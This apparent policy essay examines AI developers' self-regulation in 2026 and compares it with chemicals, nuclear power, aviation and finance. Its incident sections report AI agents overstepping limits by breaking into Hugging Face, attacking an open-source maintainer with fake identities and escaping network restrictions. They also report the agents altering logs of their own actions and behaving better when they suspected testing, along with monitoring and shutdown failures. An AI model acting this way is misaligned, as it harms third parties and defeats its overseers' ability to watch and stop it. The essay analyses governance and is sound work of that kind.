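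OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. In late May, a team inside the company noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared internal service. The security team repaired it and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the repair did not know about the messages. Agents broke into Hugging Face a week later.

Hugging Face detected the breach and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, after an alert about unusual activity in its own systems, and disclosed it publicly the next day.

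OpenAI already had software that reads a model's reasoning and raises an alarm, but did not run it on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the software using lessons from the incident. Even so, the incident looks more like a failure to use an existing safeguard than a refusal to pay for safety. A regulator could have required monitoring of internal tests, though nobody knows whether one would have thought of it before July.

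The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and Amodei judged the economic damage minimal. After the incident, OpenAI isolated the research model, delayed some training, extended its monitoring to such tests and invited METR to investigate. OpenAI reported "significant cost and delays" but gave no figure.

California's SB 53 may have required OpenAI to report to the state. Under the law, a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some agents had altered the records of their own actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated. But reports under SB 53 go to officials and stay confidential. No AI law appears to have required OpenAI's detailed public account or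 METR's investigation.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government that tests frontier models, discovered on 28 July that some agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute's count of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

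Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AI agents the institute was testing tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it. The institute had left internet access on and switched off the models' protections against hacking. It disclosed the incident by 6 August, nine days after discovering it, although no British AI law required it to. The institute said no harm resulted.

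In October the institute described its follow-up in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). When it replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also more often said that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over to real work. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

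This case is awkward for both sides of the dispute. A government body found the problem and neither developer did, which supports outside testing. But the same body had let the agents reach the public. Officials who inspect dangerous models need to contain them as well as the companies do, and probably better.

### Incidents that emerged late or from outside

Anthropic had reported four similar incidents of its own, all of which, it said, occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. To look for more cases, Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing as serious. The search was thorough, but it relied on one version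 of Claude to report the misconduct of others.

OpenAI was much slower to report a breach in Australia. In June one of its agents got past the restrictions on a government portal for health statistics, and the Australian authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it had no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. Separately, the research group Transluce reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign that the attempt had affected its systems.

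### What the companies stopped

Developers restrained themselves in at least six ways during the year.

| Measure | Reason given | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected organisations (April) | The model's hacking ability | About two months before a similar model went on general release |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release (August) | Hacking ability and weak security | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold for longer |
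| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | A model reached the internet during training | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Poor results in safety tests | Its successor came out in mid-November |
| Anthropic delays training its next model (November) | Time to improve security and alignment | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic delays using new models to improve later ones (November) | Fear of runaway self-improvement | 14 days for each model that advances the frontier |

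In the months after April, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The research group Epoch AI (2026) found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, so there was reason for caution. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. No law had required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. The restriction cost the company about two months of general sales but also brought it a great deal of attention.

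### OpenAI's pauses

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's August pause was the first time the company had halted any development over safety. OpenAI said it was not responding only to Hugging Face. It had also rated its unreleased Astra model a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its own safety framework required a pause.

The pause was not purely voluntary, because OpenAI could in principle have faced a penalty under SB 53 for ignoring its framework. But the maximum penalty of $1 million is trivial for a company of its size, so fear of a fine can hardly explain the decision. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay to Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

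Part of the halt lasted longer than the two weeks. When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, many research projects involving Astra or hacking were still waiting to meet tougher security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Yet the company had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, five weeks after the news of the delay. Outsiders cannot tell whether it fixed the problems quickly or accepted more risk than its framework was meant to allow.

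The September pause followed a clearer failure. On 20 September a model that OpenAI was training on an offline copy of the web reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

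In August OpenAI had written that staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If the September alert belonged to that class, staff missed the deadline by about two hours, less than a month after the company published the rule. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This would make a halt much faster, but someone or something would still have to order it.

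OpenAI first stopped the affected run, then halted all training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It said its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It promised to resume only after confirming the repair and attacking its own system to look for other gaps. No law is known to have required the pause, which lasted eleven days. OpenAI also abandoned the model involved and planned to train a replacement from scratch.

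The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for defenders of self-regulation, because OpenAI made it before the model reached any customer. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. Similar persistence had driven the attack on Hugging Face, so the company had apparently learned from that incident. However, The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and OpenAI confirmed it the day before AI executives met Trump, when the company had an obvious reason to look careful.

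### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if security and alignment had not improved enough by then. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from capabilities work to safety and security. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its software for detecting misuse improved.

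Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would use up half its lead. But Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which favours an international slowdown.

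These claims are compatible because Amodei described when one model would arrive, while Lifland estimated how far the whole field would get. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run is delayed, then use them in January. The delay could therefore weaken the company's competitive position considerably while giving the public very little extra time.

### Fourteen days or sixty

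Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, a difference he acknowledged. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes his explanation that even a limited delay gives researchers more time to study a new model and prevents the "tightest version" of the loop, in which the model immediately starts improving its successor. Amodei also called the 14-day wait an experiment and said Anthropic might lengthen it.

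This explains why 14 days is better than none, but not why Anthropic chose 14 instead of 60. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reads the essay in much the same way, as an offer to wait longer only if OpenAI and other competitors do too. He objects that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. He calculates that if six more generations of models separated us from an AI nobody could stop, waiting 14 days for each would delay that AI by 84 days.

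Two more detailed estimates, both made with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, fall in the same range. One is Lifland's, and the other is in Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days |
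| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for 60 days |

The total delay can exceed the wait because the wait applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock explain that it does not grow much larger because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The estimates share one underlying model, so their agreement does not independently confirm them, and Lifland stresses that his own are very uncertain. He also generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

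Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By these estimates, even the wait he wants the law to require would add well under half a year. He proposes it alongside other measures.

Amodei both set Anthropic's 14-day rule and proposed the 60-day legal one, so the difference between them is unusually direct evidence on self-regulation. It suggests that a frontier developer acting alone will accept a much weaker limit than the one it thinks everyone should follow. Amodei could fairly reply that a 60-day wait puts Anthropic at less of a disadvantage when its rivals must wait too, which is itself an argument for a binding rule.

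### How well the defenders' account fits

Companies were fairly good at finding problems in models they were about to release. OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 because of its own tests, and Anthropic recognised the danger of Mythos Preview before selling it widely. They were worse at noticing harm to others. Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI knew its agents had caused it, the British institute discovered what Mythos 5 had done in its test, and Transluce reported the apparent attack on the Education Department.

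This pattern makes commercial sense. A company has to study a model before selling it, but an agent that quietly attacks a stranger's website during an internal test does not affect any product. Requiring companies to monitor internal tests, or to tell victims promptly, would address a weakness that customers cannot see and so cannot punish.

The companies also disclosed more than critics sometimes acknowledge. OpenAI reported the warnings it had missed and the failed shutdown, and it published messages in which its agents discussed whether their attack was ethical. A company interested only in its reputation would have left out most of this. But the timing of disclosure still depended heavily on the company, as the delay in telling the Australian authorities shows.

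It is harder to say how much the restraint cost, and none of the companies published a figure. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing training, because it can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. There is no evidence that OpenAI paused for this reason, but the shortage makes it hard to measure how much the company gave up.

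### How well the critics' account fits

The complaint that companies act only after something goes wrong is true of the September pause and partly true of the August one. It does not fit Anthropic's decisions in April and November, or the shelving of GPT-6.1, where the companies held back because of what a model might do. The critics can still argue that the general precautions came too late, since every frontier developer knew before July that agents sometimes cheat on tests.

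The halts were short, but length alone is a poor way to judge them. Eleven days may be enough to close a gap in a network but far too little to make a model trustworthy. The conditions for restarting matter more, and OpenAI both wrote them and decided when it had met them. An outside examiner could have confirmed or disputed that decision. Such a check may be easier in future at Anthropic, where Amodei writes that embedded evaluators have begun working with the company.

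The critics' best point is that no company's halt bound another. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, the British institute had published the case in which Anthropic's model took 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions. The institute had switched off some of those safeguards, but developers also run their own hacking tests without them, which is how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face.

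The pattern repeated in November. Google DeepMind's chief attributed recent gains in the company's Gemini models to AI that helps build its own successors. Anthropic announced its delay the next day, and Google did not announce a matching pause.

Restraint may still have spread a little. By the end of the year OpenAI and Anthropic had both delayed models, and Altman had backed Amodei's call to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict this if each firm responded to the other's caution. But the same incidents could also have frightened both firms into caution, and the timing cannot distinguish between these explanations.

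### What case reports leave out

A handful of known incidents is not enough to calculate how often AI agents misbehave. The British institute's figure of 10 runs in 122 is useful because it includes the runs where nothing happened, but it describes one challenge with some safeguards turned off. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July test, so the 700 that joined the attack were at most a few percent of the total. They still did more damage than the institute's agents because they worked together.

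The company involved also has considerable control over what outsiders learn. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could examine. Its choice excluded the first warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove almost any information from the report that was not already public. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the removals it noted in the text. The investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

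OpenAI gave METR more access and data than it had to. It had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the team back twice and supplied more data when METR pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It also admitted that it made some choices in drafting the report because it was concerned that companies might stop inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions, but any investigator who needs an invitation, however honest, will face the same pressure.

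Incidents that nobody detected or reported are missing. According to The Decoder (2026), METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the worst. Until they do, comparing companies by their number of known incidents would be misleading, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more misconduct than one that barely looks, and so could appear more dangerous.

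Decisions to stop are just as poorly recorded. The public might never have heard of GPT-6.1 Astra's failure if a newspaper had not reported it, so companies may hold back models more often than outsiders know. They may also overrule staff who ask for a halt, which no company has an incentive to announce.

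## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

Chemical manufacturers, nuclear operators, aircraft makers and stockbrokers have regulated themselves to some degree for decades. Their self-regulation is better documented than that of AI developers, and in the chemical industry, researchers have compared companies that joined a voluntary scheme with companies that did not.

### Chemicals: a code without penalties

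In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt. The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but decided by how much, and could in principle comply by using less office paper.

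Each company also graded its own progress. A board member of the association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled none by 2000, when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the leading study of the scheme.

King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, between 1987 and 1996. The scheme had only 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated typical emissions for each size and type of plant, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

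Members polluted more than similar non-members at the start, and they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox instead compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it relies on only the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the scheme did harm, but more confident that it didn't help.

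The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Emissions fell faster after 1990, but only among companies outside Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. Congress also passed much stricter clean-air rules in 1990, which could explain some of the change.

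A heavily polluting company might join to hide its record or because it wants help cutting pollution, and either motive would distort a comparison with non-members. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this by using the circumstances of a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. For example, pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey gives a company more reason to join, but should not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the scheme. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found a 7 to 9 percent increase in pollution per employee, and only in some versions of the analysis, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though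 no version found a benefit on average.

The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

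Both results can be right. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while steady pollution mostly hurts the neighbours, who may never trace it to its source. This suggests that a voluntary code would work best where members already had their own reasons to be careful. AI developers would therefore protect their trade secrets and avoid embarrassing products before they worried about harm to strangers.

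King and Lenox hoped that outside inspection would make the scheme work. The association made certification by outside auditors compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. They did not test pollution, where the scheme had done worst, so the result does not show that certification was useless. But it gives reason to doubt that audits improve safety when nobody has to act on a bad report.

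### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

American nuclear operators are the usual example of successful self-regulation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By 2011 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

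INPO's teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who know where operators cut corners. They watch a plant operate and grade it from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but reveals them to all the member companies' chief executives at a private meeting, where a bad grade is humiliating. A bad grade can also be expensive, because grades affect a plant's insurance premium and coverage, according to a 2011 presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research group.

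According to the presentation, a typical plant in the 1980s produced 63 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and shut down automatically seven times a year. By 2011 a typical plant produced 91 percent and had no automatic shutdowns, and radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

INPO does not deserve all the credit for the industry's strong record. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that licenses reactors, also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members. One of INPO's own executives gave most of the credit to power company staff in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). The record has remained strong, with the NRC putting 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category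 for 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

The political scientist Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls the success of the nuclear industry's self-regulation surprising. Much of the explanation, as his title suggests, is that another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran theirs. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill similarly concluded that an industry's reputation can depend on its "lowest-performing members", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*.

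Operators also share the cost of accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds its insurance, every operator must contribute. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, calls this a suicide pact and considers it the reason the industry created INPO. But in 1979 the contribution was at most $5 million per reactor, too little for a power company to fear much. Congress raised it to $63 million in 1988, and it is now about $160 million. Operators were probably more worried at first about losing public permission to operate, and the payments became more important later.

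Even so, peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and the company's chief executive soon left. The letter was effective because the plant was already losing money every day the government kept it shut.

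King and Lenox report that Rees called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) rarely needed to call on the NRC, but twice passed its own findings to the agency. The NRC still has the power to close plants, and says that a reactor in the lowest of its five public categories must shut down. Devanney thinks INPO's inspectors are far better than the NRC's and would give the agency less credit. INPO's inspectors may well be better, but when they find a danger they still need someone who can close the plant.

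The arrangement had another advantage that the AI industry lacks. When INPO began, state regulators set most power companies' prices and each company had its own territory, so a company could help another run its reactor safely without losing customers.

### Aviation: when the company checks for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design, but it has too few engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve tests and designs on its behalf. Since 2009 Boeing has selected and managed these employees itself.

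For years this seemed to work well. No passenger on a scheduled American airline died in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018. Then two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed abroad within five months, killing 346 people. In each case a single sensor gave a false reading, and flight-control software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

In 2020, a committee of the House of Representatives blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its concealment of information, and very poor oversight by the FAA. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a mistaken MCAS activation within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but the agency did not hear of it.

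The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS, flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, until after the plane's first crash. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without clearly telling all of them. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

The FAA had all the legal power it needed, since it could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it did not know enough to use that power. Hadfield and Clark (2026) add in *Regulatory Markets* that the agency's oversight was badly underfunded, and that government inspectors had said so repeatedly before the crashes.

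Delegation had also helped to produce the excellent record before 2018, so it was not necessarily the mistake. The problem was that the people checking for the government depended on Boeing for their careers, and their managers had a delivery schedule to meet. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA a say in who may do this work and forbidding companies to interfere with the people doing it. An evaluator embedded at an AI company would start in a better position than Boeing's employees only if the company could not choose, pay or dismiss the evaluator.

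### Finance: an industry body under an agency

Brokers in the United States answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that works under a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), more than 3,000 firms belong to FINRA because a broker that does not join cannot trade. Their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's, and most of its directors must come from outside the industry.

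FINRA writes detailed rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the treatment of customers. Major rule changes need the SEC's approval and often take a few months. Minor ones take effect at once, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently expel them. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

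This system has had serious failures. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq exchange almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the dealers' profit on each share artificially high. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to be watching the dealers, but outsiders caught them because the prices were public. The financier Bernie Madoff, whose customers' accounts were private, ran an enormous fraud until 2008, although both the industry body and the SEC had examined his firm.

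Thomas reports that the SEC has compared this model with others several times and always concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its known weaknesses. But the SEC would have to do much more work without the model, which may have influenced its judgment. Researchers can't test that judgment the way King and Lenox tested Responsible Care, because there are no brokers outside the system to compare with those in it.

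The government supervises banks more closely. At the largest American banks, examiners work on site all year and have access to internal reports and meetings. They are public employees, although fees from banks pay for much of their work. If they find a problem, their agency can order the bank to fix it, fine the bank or remove its executives. Amodei had these examiners in mind when he proposed embedded evaluators.

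Examiners stationed inside a bank can still miss problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades by its London office, and Senate investigators found that the bank had kept its resident examiners poorly informed about them. Supervisors who do find problems may not get them fixed in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its staff had seen the weaknesses but had been too slow to make the bank correct them.

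Bank regulators have had to deal with Karpf's worry that a company will hire its evaluators away. A senior examiner must wait a year after leaving the agency before working for a bank they recently supervised, and agencies move lead examiners between banks every few years. AI evaluators would need similar rules, which might be harder to apply in a field with so few employers.

### What separates success from failure

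Companies in all four industries knew more than the government did, so expertise alone cannot explain why self-regulation worked better in some than in others. The table compares other conditions that seem to have mattered.

| Condition | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Boeing 737 MAX | Brokers | American frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider can stop a company that breaks the rules | Not for breaking the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
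| Someone with power can see breaches | Emissions yes, management no | Yes | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Companies suffer for one another's accidents | In reputation | In reputation and money | Very little | A little | In reputation, perhaps |
| Companies can share safety knowledge without helping a rival | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |

Only the nuclear industry met every condition, so it is hard to tell which of them it could have done without. The 737 MAX shows that the power to punish does little good if the regulator cannot see what is happening. Responsible Care had the opposite problem, because anyone could look up its members' emissions but the association never punished any members.

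Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes how a scheme fails when the conditions it needs are missing. Careless companies join to improve their image, members promise more than they do, and everyone leaves the expensive work to others. A scheme can also weaken the pressure that created it. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after the Bhopal disaster, and that this spillover shrank once the industry set up its self-regulation scheme. Members then had less reason to prevent one another's mistakes, because those mistakes harmed them less.

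Frontier AI currently meets few of these conditions. No American agency has clear legal power to halt the training of a dangerous model, and California's fines are too small to deter a large developer. Breaches are also hard to detect. Hugging Face found the summer's attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible, and there is no public register of AI incidents comparable to the one for toxic emissions.

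It is less clear whether developers suffer for one another's accidents. A disaster at one company could easily lead to strict laws for all of them, as the nuclear industry feared after Three Mile Island, but it could also bring customers to a rival. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, much as a manufacturer might advertise after a competitor's recall.

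AI has one advantage in that it has so few frontier developers. An inspector could know each of them well, and none could hide among thousands of others as Madoff did. But an AI inspector would face new models every few months, whereas nuclear inspectors in 1995 were looking at many of the same reactors as in 1985.

### Three plans for supervised self-regulation

Several proposals try to create the conditions for self-regulation that AI lacks. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) calls for an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight. Thomas wants a version of FINRA for AI. Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that government-licensed private regulators compete for developers' business.

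| | Google | Thomas | Hadfield and Clark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules? | Each developer at first, the new body later | The industry body, with an agency's approval | The government sets goals and private regulators choose methods |
| Who checks developers? | Auditors that developers hire | The industry body or outside auditors | A licensed regulator that the developer chooses |
| Who can punish a developer? | The new body, with penalties not yet specified | The industry body, or the agency if it fails to act | The private regulator |
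| Who can punish the checker? | Not specified | The agency can overrule the industry body | The government can withdraw its licence |

### Google's standards body

Google has proposed a body called a frontier AI regulatory organization. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Independent directors and industry representatives would sit on the board, and a department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee the organization. Because industry would fund it, the organization could offer salaries high enough to attract AI specialists, which few government agencies can do.

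The body would start with modest powers. Each developer would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing a significantly new model, the developer would also declare to the body that it had followed the framework. Once the body had agreed on technical standards, developers might also have to submit their models to audits against those standards.

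Until then, auditors would check companies against rules the companies wrote themselves, as under the September accord, and the first stage would add little to the laws of California and Illinois. Google also wants companies to be able to correct problems before the auditor finishes the report, which would go only to the new body. Outsiders caught the Nasdaq dealers by studying public prices, and nobody could do the same with confidential audits, though some secrecy makes sense for security flaws.

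The audits might not be compulsory. Google's paper says the body could ensure that companies take part, but in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Google's announcement of the paper, Walker (2026) calls the audits "voluntary".

The paper names several existing bodies as models, but they differ more than it suggests. State boards, not the American Medical Association, license doctors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is a better model, and its history supports a tougher approach than Google's first stage. Before Congress created it in 2002, the large accounting firms reviewed one another's work, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review only weeks after Enron went bankrupt. The board that replaced this system can inspect and fine auditors.

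The plan also leaves a gap around models that companies don't intend to release. Google wants the body to judge models by whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to verify safety practices before a public release, but the Hugging Face attack involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, also criticises the limits Google sets.

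### A FINRA for AI

Thomas's version is stronger because a new law would authorize penalties and require every company above certain thresholds of size, spending or computing power to join. The Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry group, would become the regulator, and a new agency would approve its rules and could change its decisions.

Thomas gives the example of a model that scores above a danger threshold on a test of biological knowledge. The developer would have to run further safety tests and report the results before releasing it. If the developer released the model without doing so, the Forum could suspend the model and fine the company. If the Forum did nothing, the agency could go to court itself. Since every rival would face the same rule, no company would lose business by obeying it. The law would also protect members from antitrust claims when they agreed on standards.

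Unlike FINRA, however, an AI body could not risk offending any of its members. FINRA's budget averages about $430,000 per firm across 3,000 firms. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, so each would supply around a twelfth of the money. Each would also have a seat on the board, and a director from OpenAI might hesitate to vote for suspending Google's model if Google would soon be voting on OpenAI's.

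Thomas acknowledges this danger and relies on independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to step in. With so few companies to watch, the agency could follow each case closely, but to do so it would need much of the expertise that the industry body was meant to provide.

Speed could be a problem too. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much power Congress can hand to a private body. If the same reasoning applied to an industry body overseeing AI, it might have to wait for a government agency's review even when it needed to act fast.

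A City Journal essay also recommends the FINRA model but would have the industry design the body before asking Congress for enforcement powers. It quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who writes that companies govern themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". If self-regulation did stave off intervention, Congress might never grant the enforcement powers, and AI would be left with something much like Responsible Care.

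### Private regulators that compete

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to regulate AI, and that companies have no right to decide for everyone how much risk is acceptable. They propose that the government set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators would develop ways to achieve it and apply for a licence, and every company in the field would have to hire one of them.

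Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as their example for frontier models. A government expert group would license private firms that could show, with high confidence, that a model would not help terrorists make a dangerous toxin. Each developer would have to contract with one of these firms, which could impose requirements and collect fines. The government could suspend or cancel the licence of a firm that did poor work. Competition would encourage the firms to invent cheaper and better tests.

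Private regulators could also have an incentive to go easy on their customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the companies that sold mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. Hadfield and Clark discuss this case and conclude that their system of private regulators would work only if the government watched the regulators closely and was ready to take away their licences.

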